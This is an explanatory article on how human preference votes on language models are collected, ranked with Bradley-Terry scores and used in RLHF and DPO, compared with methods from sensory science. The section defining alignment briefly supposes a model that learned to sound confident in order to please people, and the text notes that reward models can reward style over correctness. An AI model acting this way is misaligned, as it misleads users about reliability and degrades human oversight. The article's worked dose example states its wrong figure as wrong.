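# What human preference comparisons of language models actually measure

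## How people compare language models and what the results are used for

In a preference comparison of language models, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, the text a user types, and says which is better. The person judging, called a labeler, may be a paid annotator, a specialist or a member of the public voting on a website. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests.

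Developers, companies and at least one government now collect these judgments on a large scale and use them to rank models and train new ones. Comparisons are useful partly because most requests to a chatbot, such as for a cover letter or advice, have no answer key. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each out of ten consistently with other people.

### One comparison, step by step

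Arena is the best-known public voting site. Its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A person types a prompt, and the site shows two models' answers with the models' names hidden. The site reveals which model wrote each answer only after the person votes, then draws new models for the next answer.

The models' names stay hidden because voters may favor an answer if they know it comes from a famous company. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings.

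Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, works in much the same way and lets people chat with both models for as long as they like before choosing. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. In about 89% of them, the person voted after only one exchange.

Compar:IA also accepts ties. So did the voting behind Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 comparisons that stores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. NVIDIA gives annotators five grades of preference and a separate vote for "both bad". The separate vote is useful because the preference grades only compare the two answers and don't show whether either is good.

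The voting procedure is clearer than the question voters are asked to answer. Arena's *How It Works* gives three versions of that question within a few lines: which answer suits the voter's needs, which is best, and which the voter prefers. A person could reasonably answer these differently. The Compar:IA website adds criteria such as relevance or usefulness, but voters there still give a preference.

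A hypothetical example shows how someone can prefer an answer that would lead to a wrong dose. A nurse has an order for 180 mg of a drug and a bottle labeled 120 mg per 5 ml, and asks how many milliliters to give. Answer A gives the correct volume, 7.5 ml, and explains in two plain sentences that the liquid contains 24 mg per ml and 180 divided by 24 is 7.5. Answer B is a page long, with a kind remark about the value of double-checking, the formula under a heading, key numbers in bold, a checklist for giving liquid medicines safely and an offer of further help. The nurse votes for B, even though its result of 8.5 ml would deliver 204 mg, about 13% too much.

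### Who the labelers are

On a public site, the voters are volunteers who write their own prompts. Compar:IA requires no account and pays nobody, according to *compar:IA*, a paper by the team behind the site (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The team expects voters to lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and schools and universities use the site heavily. Because the site may publish any prompt, people hold back confidential and work-related questions, so a nurse would rarely ask about a real patient there. Health and medicine account for about 3% of prompts. The team also can't see whether a voter read both answers before choosing.

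By contrast, a developer, or a labeling company it hires, gives paid labelers prompts and answers with written instructions on what "better" should mean and which quality comes first when two conflict. If the instructions put correctness first, a labeler who does the calculation in the nurse's case should vote for A.

Volunteers also usually judge answers to their own questions, while paid labelers often judge answers to someone else's. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) treat this as a basic choice in any evaluation, between the first-person view of the user and the third-party view of someone who took no part in the exchange. The person who asked knows whether she wanted just a number or an explanation, but a third party has to guess.

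Experts are labelers who can check an answer against their own knowledge, as a pharmacist can check a dose or a programmer can check code. They are scarcer and cost more than other labelers. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate arenas for professional fields, with controlled groups of participants, because votes from the general public may not reflect how well a model does professional work.

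Paid work is a larger business than public voting, though public voting gets most of the attention. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the annualized revenue of Mercor, which supplies human labelers, above one billion dollars, about ten times Arena's. Such companies sell many kinds of training work besides preference comparisons, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

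### Arena and Compar:IA in 2026

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in April 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. In April 2025, the company's blog reported a total of 3 million votes. Fourteen months later, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, over 700 million conversations and more than 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months* (2026).

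Each ranking draws on only some of those votes. The text ranking that Arena (2026) showed on November 18 used 9,191,536 votes and covered 422 models. Other rankings cover images, video, search and web development. The site also collects votes on named models, which it keeps for research and leaves out of the public rankings.

Arena doesn't charge voters. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how people judge their models. By June 2026 the service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, though this is not subscription income because customers pay for what they use. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

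Some of the developers who buy the service also have models in Arena's rankings. The Next Web notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch a model. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames to see how the public responds to them.

Compar:IA is far smaller and has no commercial side. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate launched it in October 2024, partly because most public preference data is in English. By February 7, 2026, it had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes and reactions, and about 89% of its data was in French. A vote covers a whole conversation, while a reaction is feedback on a single message. The team filters out conversations that appear to contain personal data and publishes the rest, which makes Compar:IA unusually open to study. It has also published its own ranking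 since November 2025.

### Ranking models and training them

A site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score, which gives each model one number so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. The result resembles a chess rating list. Companies use these lists to advertise and to decide which model to buy. Developers can use the votes to choose between versions of a model before release. LMArena told its users in 2025 that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones are released.

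After its first round of training, a language model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore have to teach it what people want from an answer. Because they cannot write that down as a formula, they collect examples of people choosing between answers.

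A labeler may need a minute or more for one comparison, while training may require scores for vast numbers of new answers. The developer therefore builds a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for the labeler. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The developer trains it on thousands of past comparisons. Suppose it currently gives the nurse's answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B a score of 0.9, but the labeler chose B. Training then adjusts the reward model slightly so that B's score rises relative to A's. After many comparisons, the reward model can predict fairly often which of two answers people would prefer, including answers that no person has read.

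Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that the language model does not collapse into strange text that happens to score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later method, direct preference optimization, also starts from human comparisons but skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

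Neither method takes the labeler's reasons as input. If long, warm, well-formatted answers tend to win, a reward model will learn to give them high scores, whether people chose them for their content or their style.

### What the nurse's vote could mean

The site records that B beat A. Any of these could lie behind it:

- She did not do the sum, and took the careful layout as a sign that the figure was right.
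- She did the sum, got it wrong herself, and agreed with B.
- She saw the mistake but wanted the method and the checklist, which she can use again tomorrow.
- She found A curt and B kind.
- She was testing chatbots with no patient in mind, and judged which one she would rather talk to.
- She glanced at both and picked the one that looked like more work.
- She had no real preference, and on another day would have clicked A.

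A vote for A would be nearly as hard to read. She might have checked the arithmetic, or she might just like short answers.

*Correctness* is whether an answer's claims are true or its solution works. A is correct, and B is wrong about the figure that matters most. *Helpfulness* is how well an answer serves the person's purpose in asking. A correct answer to the wrong question is unhelpful, while B's checklist might be useful to a student nurse despite the error. But if the person needed to measure out a dose in the next two minutes, B doesn't help. *Presentation* is an answer's length, formatting, tone and wording, as distinct from what it asserts. A clear layout can make an answer easier to use.

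Capability and alignment are properties of a model, and a single answer isn't enough to determine either. *Capability* is what a model can do. The model behind B may well be able to divide 180 by 24 and have made a mistake this once, and the model behind A may be unable to explain the method if the nurse asks. *Alignment* is whether a model pursues what its users and developers intend, honestly and within limits, including when nobody can check. A model that had learned to sound sure of its figures in order to please people would have an alignment problem, and its answer might look the same as B.

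A vote is a measurement, so it can be judged by its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistently a judgment comes out the same when it is repeated, by the same nurse next week or by another nurse today. *Validity* is how well a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. A vote can be reliable but invalid for a given purpose. If a hundred nurses all chose B, their votes would be excellent evidence of what nurses choose but poor evidence of whether the dose is correct.

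Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between quality, such as accuracy and fluency, and preference, such as enjoyment and satisfaction. In their example, a reader thinks a story is good but doesn't like it. Food scientists have long measured the two separately, asking ordinary consumers what they like and trained panels to describe the food's properties. Comparisons of language models usually combine both in a single choice.

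Zilinskas and colleagues write that arena rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability, and Compar:IA describes its own ranking in the same terms. This describes the procedure fairly but doesn't explain what the preference is based on. A vote might reflect correctness, helpfulness, presentation, or some mixture of them that varies with the question and the person judging.

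## How sensory science separates liking from trained judgment

Food companies had to make sense of ambiguous preferences long before chatbots existed. A company that replaces the butter in a biscuit with a cheaper fat wants to know whether anyone will notice, how the taste has changed and whether customers will mind. Sensory science, the study of how people perceive products through their senses, treats these as separate questions, each with its own kind of test and its own judges. Lawless (2013), in *Overview of Sensory Evaluation*, calls matching the method to the question the field's central dogma. These are the usual arrangements:

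| | Difference test | Descriptive analysis | Liking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can people tell the products apart? | Which properties does each product have, and how strong are they? | How much do people like the product, or which one do they prefer? |
| Judges | Often company employees with a normal sense of taste and smell | A trained panel | Untrained people who regularly use this kind of product |
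| Usual number | 40 to 80 | 8 to 12 | 100 or more |
| Result | Number of correct choices, compared with guessing | A profile of the product | An average liking score or a share of votes |

In all these tests, judges work alone, usually in booths, and know each sample only by a random three-digit number. Arena hides models' names for the same reason.

### Difference tests

In a triangle test, a taster gets three biscuits, two made to one recipe and one to another, and has to pick the odd one out. Half the tasters get two biscuits from the old recipe and one from the new, and the other half get the reverse. Tasters can't answer "I can't tell", so someone who notices no difference has to guess and has a one in three chance of being right.

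With 60 tasters, about 20 would choose correctly even if the recipes tasted identical. Luck could push that number up a little, so the tester needs a threshold. For N tasters, the number of correct choices has to reach at least

N/3 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 1/3 × 2/3)

N/3 is the number of correct answers expected from guessing. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the result from that number. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets a threshold that guessing alone would reach only about 5% of the time, and the 0.5 corrects for counting in whole people. For 60 tasters the sum is 20 + 0.5 + 6.0, or 26.5, so at least 27 have to choose correctly.

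The 60 tasters can reach 27 correct answers even if only 10 or 11 of them taste a difference, because about 16 or 17 of the others will guess correctly. Passing the test therefore shows that some people can tell the recipes apart, but not what they noticed or whether they cared. Failing it shows even less, because too few tasters or careless preparation can hide a real difference.

In *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers*, Borcherding, Booth and colleagues (2026) used triangle tests on four compounds that were more concentrated in the least popular of 18 lagers than in the most popular. Eighteen panelists did each test twice. They couldn't reliably pick out a glass of water containing the compounds. When the researchers added the compounds to the most popular beer, the panelists could pick out the altered glass, which they described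 as sharper and more bitter.

### Descriptive analysis

A trained panel produces a profile of a product, which lists its properties and gives a number for the strength of each. Lawless gives a sample ballot for peanut butter that has 19 scales, including visible oil, roasted aroma, stickiness and lingering bitterness, but no place to record enjoyment. On each scale, the panelist marks a point between two extremes, such as "not sticky" and "very sticky".

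Most modern panels use some version of Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, which Herbert Stone, Joel Sidel and others developed in the early 1970s. *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, by Heymann, King and Hopfer, describes an earlier method in which the panel agreed as a group on a single description of each product. Stone and Sidel kept the group discussion for choosing the vocabulary, but had each panelist score the products alone, several times. Researchers could then check whether the difference between two products was larger than the differences among panelists, or among one panelist's repeated scores for the same product.

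Heymann and her co-authors put a word on the ballot only if the panel leader can make a sample that demonstrates it, which allows "green vegetable" but excludes "yummy." The leader also makes clear to panelists that their own preferences don't matter. The resulting profile can be very detailed, but Lawless warns that a practiced panel may find differences that aren't important to consumers.

### Liking tests

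The standard liking scale has nine points and comes from the US Army. It runs from 1, "dislike extremely", through 5, "neither like nor dislike", to 9, "like extremely". Researchers usually average the scores, but they also need to look at their spread, because an average of 5 could come from a hundred indifferent people or from a mix of people who love the product and people who hate it.

In a paired preference test, consumers try two products and choose the one they like better. Most sensory scientists prefer not to offer a "no preference" option. They also vary which product comes first, because people may favor the first thing they try. If two products were equally popular, about 50 of 100 people would choose each. Either product could still come out ahead by luck, so the test is two-sided. At the usual 5% significance level, the winner needs at least 61 of the 100 votes.

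People can prefer one product while disliking both. Govender, Pillay and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, dealt with this by asking 120 adults in rural South Africa to choose which of two dishes they preferred and to rate each dish on a five-point scale of faces. NVIDIA's separate "both bad" vote does a similar job for language models.

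The share of votes a product wins is also a poor guide to how much more people like it, because a small improvement can win easily if most people notice it. Borcherding and colleagues gave two preference tests to 32 people who liked strongly flavored lagers. In one test, the researchers took the least popular beer and added compounds that were more plentiful in the most popular one. The improved version won 67% of the votes, but its average liking score was 5.7, against 5.5 for the original. In the other test, 77% preferred the most popular beer to a version containing the four compounds from the triangle tests, and the liking scores were 6.6 and 5.3. The winning shares were only ten percentage points apart, but the gap in liking was more than six times as large in the second test.

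### Why each group gets only its own questions

ISO 5495, the international standard for comparing two samples, covers two tests. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* (Sipos, Galambosi and colleagues, 2025) explains that judges may choose either the sample with more of a certain property, such as sweetness, or the one they prefer. The forms can look almost identical, with two coded samples and one question, but the judges should be different. A related standard, ISO 8587, recommends 12 to 15 selected or expert assessors for ranking several products by a property and requires at least 60 consumers of each type for ranking them by preference.

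In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela give the usual reasons for not asking trained panels what they like. Training teaches panelists to ignore their own preferences and focus on specific properties, so they no longer judge a product as a customer would. A panel of about ten people is also too small to represent a market.

Consumers also don't share a vocabulary. Even people in training may use the same word for different things. Several people on Heymann and her co-authors' wine panel called a sample "woody", which a consumer survey would have counted as agreement. When the leader produced a reference sample made with oak chips, they argued, because some of them had meant the smell of a forest floor. The panel replaced "woody" with "oak" and "mushroom".

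People can also be wrong about what is bothering them. In Food Technology's *The State of Sensory Science*, Dolores Oreskovich of Nestlé Health Science describes how consumers may call a product too sweet when the trained panel's data show that the problem is too much vanilla. The complaint is real, but cutting the sugar would be the wrong fix.

A further worry is that analytical questions may change the liking that researchers are trying to measure.

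### Experiments in which analysis changed liking

Prescott, Lee and Kim found in 2011 that people who only rated how much they liked a tea drink gave it higher liking scores on average than people who also rated its sensory properties. The researchers suggested that liking normally comes from taking in a drink as a whole, and that rating its properties makes people attend to its parts separately.

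That experiment took place under controlled conditions. *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation* (Galiñanes Plaza, Saulais and Delarue, 2022) reports a similar comparison during ordinary lunches at a university cafeteria in France. The kitchen served a homemade margherita pizza one week, its usual partly homemade version the next, and a ready-made pizza the week after. At the checkout, the researchers gave diners who had chosen the pizza one of two questionnaires at random. Diners with the short one only scored their liking from 0 to 10. Those with the long one also rated tomato flavor, saltiness, fattiness, cheese flavor and softness.

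In all, 273 people rated a pizza. After the researchers adjusted for how long diners felt they had queued, the homemade pizza scored 6.97 on the short questionnaire and 5.82 on the long one. Scores for the other pizzas didn't differ significantly between questionnaires, and neither did scores for bread, which another 200 diners rated. The homemade pizza came first on the short questionnaire, though its lead over the usual pizza wasn't statistically significant. On the long one, the usual pizza scored significantly higher than both others. A caterer could therefore have chosen a different pizza depending on which questionnaire it used.

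The ranking of the pizzas is uncertain, because each diner ate only one and the six groups had 39 to 55 people each. The drop in the homemade pizza's score is better evidence, because diners on the same day got their questionnaires at random. It's unclear how general the effect is. Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which the form of the questions did not appear to change liking. They suspect the effect is stronger for unfamiliar foods and for foods people like a lot.

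Neither experiment can show which liking score was right. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, used expert opinion as a standard. In their first study, 49 college students gave their preferences among brands of strawberry jam, and those who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't. In the second study, 243 students gave their preferences among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did.

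Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw attention to things that are easy to put into words but matter little. They also suggest that evaluating many attributes can make every option look middling, so people distinguish less between them.

It's debatable whether this did the students any harm. Someone choosing jam to eat herself isn't mistaken to prefer one that experts rate poorly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude could even be better informed, but they argue that the change can have bad consequences. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that analyzing a product sometimes changes the preference people report.

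### Objections to the rule

Some sensory scientists dispute such a strict division. Ares and Varela trace the debate to a 1996 article in which Moskowitz argued that consumers can rate sensory properties accurately, with results similar to a trained panel's. Ares and two colleagues later found partial support for this in a study of vanilla milk desserts. Most of the consumers couldn't use an intensity scale to show differences in texture, but the average of all the consumers' ratings showed the same differences between desserts as a trained panel found.

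Averaging people's answers helps when their mistakes are unrelated, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a mistake they share. If most consumers mistake vanilla for sweetness, the estimate from a larger survey will be more precise but still wrong.

Ares and Varela also argue that trained panelists don't work like laboratory instruments, because panelists' responses depend on the context and the test procedure. They advise choosing the panel to suit the purpose and giving consumers easier tasks, such as sorting products into groups or ticking words that apply.

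In *"I Like It!" Preference Actions Separated from Hedonic Reactions*, the psychologist David Booth (2016) makes the more basic objection that researchers have misunderstood the nine-point scale. Its inventors called it a Food Preference Scale, but others renamed it the Hedonic Scale, which implies that it measures pleasure. Booth argues that a high score shows only that a person readily accepts the product. In his experiment, some participants felt an intense physical thrill, but only from levels of stimulation that they strongly disliked.

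Booth also thinks researchers have largely created the gap between sensory description and preference themselves. He would change something specific in the product and see how people's judgments respond, rather than collect descriptions and preferences separately and look for statistical links. For example, a researcher could make lemonade with several amounts of sugar and ask someone how close each glass comes to her ideal. Her answers would show how sugar affects her preference. To have her judge the sweetness too, the researcher could give her a scale that includes "just right".

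This is a good argument against assuming that description and preference need separate groups of people. But Booth's method works because the researcher knows what changed between the glasses. When two products differ in dozens of ways, the researcher can't tell from a preference for one why it was preferred.

### Predicting liking from a panel's profile

Companies that keep the two kinds of judgment apart still need to connect them, because a product developer who knows only that customers prefer B doesn't know what to change. Preference mapping connects them statistically. A trained panel and a group of consumers taste the same products. The analyst uses the panel's profiles to place the products on a map, with similar ones close together, and then works out how each consumer's liking varies across the map.

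Suppose the panel has scored some sweets for chewiness and stickiness. The simplest model of one person's liking is

liking = a + b × chewiness + c × stickiness

The analyst chooses a, b and c to fit that person's scores as closely as possible. If they are 4, 0.5 and −0.3, this person likes chewy sweets and dislikes sticky ones. The model predicts a liking of 7.4 for a new sweet with a chewiness of 8 and a stickiness of 2, but only 3.4 for one with a chewiness of 3 and a stickiness of 7. Another person may have quite different numbers. Real maps usually combine many properties into two or three dimensions, and some models include an ideal point, since people may want more sweetness only up to a certain level.

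*Texture Matters* (Izaber‐Ludwig, Catruc and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of data in a simpler way. Ten trained panelists tasted 30 fruit gums and ticked which of 14 properties each one had. The researchers sorted the sweets into soft, sticky, chewy and hard groups and chose three from each group for a consumer test. At a public science event, 147 visitors each rated four of these 12 sweets on the nine-point scale. Chewy gelatine sweets scored highest, averaging up to 7.3. Stickiness made sweets based on starch or pectin less popular. A harder texture made plant-based sweets more popular but gelatine sweets less so.

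People may also differ in what they want. In the beer study, 134 consumers divided into two groups of almost equal size, one preferring strongly flavored lagers and the other milder ones. The beer with the highest average rating across both groups could be one that neither group especially liked.

Preference maps show which properties go with liking, but those properties may not cause it. Chewy sweets, for example, might be popular because they also happen to have better flavors. Borcherding and colleagues predicted liking from chemical measurements rather than a panel's profile, then tested the prediction by adding the compounds to beer. People's preferences changed as predicted, which is much better evidence of cause than the original correlation. This kind of experiment is also close to what Booth recommends.

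### Votes on language models as liking tests

A vote on Arena or Compar:IA is essentially a blind paired preference test with untrained judges, though the procedure is less controlled than in a food laboratory. Consumers in a taste test all try the same two products, but Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they mostly compare different pairs of answers. Nobody checks whether a voter regularly uses chatbots for the kind of task in the prompt.

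A ranking based on these votes is not a descriptive profile. If 61 of 100 shoppers prefer one cola to another, that doesn't mean the preferred cola contains less sugar. A company makes the same kind of mistake if it picks the higher-ranked of two models because it wants fewer factual errors.

Paid labeling often mixes sensory science's two kinds of test, analysis and preference, because labelers follow instructions about correctness and helpfulness but give one overall verdict. A sensory scientist would have qualified people check the dose in the nurse's question, and would separately ask nurses which answer they would rather receive. When judges rank products on several properties, ISO 8587 requires a separate test for each, with new codes and a different order. This helps keep a judgment about one property from influencing the next, a problem known as the halo effect.

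Adding questions to the ballot might not solve the problem. The pizza experiment suggests that having to rate accuracy, clarity and tone could change which answer a labeler prefers. A developer could test whether this happens with text by randomly assigning labelers long or short ballots.

Food companies sometimes send products home with people and ask for their opinions only after they have used the products for a while. Lawless considers these tests more realistic than a tasting at a test center, though they cost more. Chatbot votes are more like the quick tasting. Most people on Compar:IA vote after a single exchange, before they could have found out whether the chatbot's advice worked.

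### Where the parallel breaks down

People can't perceive that a statement is false the way they taste sweetness. If an answer gives a dose as 8.5 ml when the correct dose is 7.5 ml, a nurse has to do the calculation or look up the dose to find the error. Training in how to describe an answer's style wouldn't help her find it, even if it made her judgments very consistent.

In a triangle test with three copies of the nurse's answer, two giving 7.5 ml and one giving 8.5 ml, almost everyone would find the odd one out. This would show that people can tell the answers apart, but not that any of them knew which dose was right.

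The correctness of a language model's answer is more like a food's safety than its flavor. A chicken salad can taste delicious and still contain salmonella. Even the best tasting panel can't detect the bacteria, so a company sends a sample to a laboratory.

Correctness also depends on a standard outside the judge. Julien Delarue, who co-wrote the pizza study, points out in the *Food Technology* interview that when two panelists disagree about a flavor, neither has to be wrong. They may perceive it differently, and the panel's average is a reasonable summary. But if half the nurses say 7.5 ml and half say 8.5 ml, the average is 8 ml, which is also wrong.

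The jam experiment suggests that analyzing jams may lead people away from the ones they would enjoy most, so a researcher studying liking has reason not to ask for analysis. But a labeler judging a dose needs to do the calculation to find an error. The same labeler might reasonably judge a birthday poem by her first reaction and check the dose line by line.

Many answers need both kinds of judgment. Someone has to check the dose, but the nurse can judge well whether an explanation is clear to her or its tone is too curt. A preference test can capture her judgment.

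## How votes are turned into a score

Arena's text ranking of November 22, 2026 covered 427 models, which could form 90,951 pairs. Voters have probably never compared many of those pairs, because the list runs from chatbots of early 2023 to models released that month. Raw win rates wouldn't rank the models fairly, since a model can win more often just by facing weaker opponents.

Arena first used the Elo system from chess. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group then running the site, an Elo rating changes after every game by an amount that depends on how far the result differed from the prediction, and recent games count for more. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model mostly stays the same, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. Arena now uses the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates scores from all the votes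 at once. According to Arena's FAQ, Bradley-Terry is also easy to extend, for example to adjust for style.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952, gives each language model a positive number for its strength. The chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time.

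A model's score, s, is the natural logarithm of its strength. Subtracting one score from another gives the logarithm of the odds, so the same rule becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

A site can rank two models that voters have never compared directly by multiplying odds from each model's comparisons with other models. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C just as often, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning.

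A logistic regression on the votes produces the scores. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the procedure for Compar:IA. Each vote is a row in a table with one column per model. The first model in the comparison gets +1, the second −1 and the others 0. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if the second did. The regression finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

With three or more models, the scores may have to be a compromise. Suppose each pair among A, B and C gets 100 votes, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. Scores that matched the first two results would predict 69 wins for A over C, so no set of scores can match all three. The best fit predicts 57 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C and 63 for A over C.

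### What a lead of 30 points means

Ranking sites rescale the scores so that they look like chess ratings. On that scale, where D is A's lead in points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. Sites also add a constant such as 1000. Arena calls the whole conversion "purely cosmetic" because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

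For a lead of 30 points, the odds are 10 to the power of 30/400, or about 1.19 to 1, which is a 54% chance of winning. The top ten models on Arena in late November were even closer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, also lists the scores below, with margins of error and numbers of votes. The last column applies the formula.

| Model | Score | Votes | Predicted wins per 100 against first place |
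|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 48 |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 46 |
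| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 46 |

The tenth-ranked model should still win 46 of 100 votes against the top-ranked one. In a taste test with 100 consumers, 54 votes to 46 would be well short of the 61 needed to rule out luck. Arena has far more votes, but luck still makes the order uncertain, so it publishes a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow. On these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth.

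Models differ more on some tasks. In Arena's web development ranking the same week, first place was 77 points ahead of tenth, so the leader would be expected to beat the tenth-place model about 61% of the time.

The win rate that a given lead implies depends on how ties are counted. Zilinskas and colleagues left ties out, so a 30-point lead on their scale means winning 54% of the votes that picked a winner. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. In the Arena votes they studied, about 35% of comparisons between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a 30-point lead on Arena means about 37 wins, 28 losses and 35 ties in every 100 votes, so the leading model wins 57% of the votes that picked a winner.

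### Thurstone's model

Sensory scientists often use an older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. A taster's impression of the same biscuit varies from one bite to the next. Thurstone assumed that the impressions of each product form a bell curve around an average, and that the taster chooses whichever product makes the stronger impression at that moment. The less appealing product therefore wins sometimes, and more often when the curves overlap more. The model measures the distance between the averages in units of the curves' spread, their standard deviation.

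Suppose one biscuit wins 75% of the votes. If impressions of the two biscuits vary independently and by the same amount, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that of either one. On a standard bell curve, 75% of values lie below 0.674. The two average impressions are therefore 0.674 × 1.41, or about 0.95, standard deviations of a single biscuit's impressions apart.

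A Bradley-Terry fit would turn the same 75% into a lead of 191 points. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model give very similar predictions, so the choice rarely matters much, but Thurstone's units make it easier to see how small some leads are. The 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena equal about 0.13 standard deviations, which means the standard deviation of impressions of a single model is more than seven times the gap between the two models' averages.

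Thurstone's model also allows impressions of two products to rise and fall together. Two versions of the same chatbot tend to write alike, so a voter who dislikes the style will rate both lower, and the choice depends on the few differences between them. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, a distance of 0.95 produces an 83% win rate, compared with 75% if they are uncorrelated. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this, because a given gap in score always predicts the same win rate.

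Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The effective gap between two versions of one model, measured in log-odds, was 1.37 times the gap implied by their scores. It was 1.26 times for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. For example, results against shared opponents implied that Llama 3 70B would beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them.

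A smaller set of votes from 2025 suggested the same effect, though less clearly. The effect also shrinks when ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena, and correcting for it barely changes the order of the ranking. It matters more to a developer deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one. That developer should look at direct votes between the two versions, if there are enough.

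### What a single score leaves out

Bradley-Terry scores rank all models on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores must favor A over C. People's votes can instead form a cycle, in which C usually beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on warmth. If each wins 60% of the votes in that matchup, the fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is also what it would predict if voters had no preference.

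The regression also has no column for the voter's reasons. Style control adds columns only for measured differences in length and formatting.

The scores have no natural zero either. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, so a score of 1527 doesn't mean that a model's answers are good. Votes of "both bad" give some information about whether answers are good, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena data, leaves them out before fitting. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across Arena's rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1502 for text and 1822 for web development, which doesn't mean it is better at building websites than at conversation.

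The mix of prompts can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of programming questions but only 40% of writing tasks. A wins 55% of comparisons overall if half the prompts are programming questions and the rest are writing tasks, but only 46% if a fifth are programming questions.

The choice of pairs can also change the scores. Take the earlier example in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each by 60 to 40. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A leads B by 47 points. If the site collects ten times as many votes on A against C, with the same 60% result, A's lead over B falls to 37 points, even though the result between A and B hasn't changed. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that some pairs appear more often than others in Arena's data.

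### What the fit recovers when its assumptions fail

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model produces scores whether or not the model is true. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains what those scores mean. If the model holds, the fit recovers the true chance of each answer beating any other, given enough data. Otherwise, it gives the closest predictions that a single scale allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

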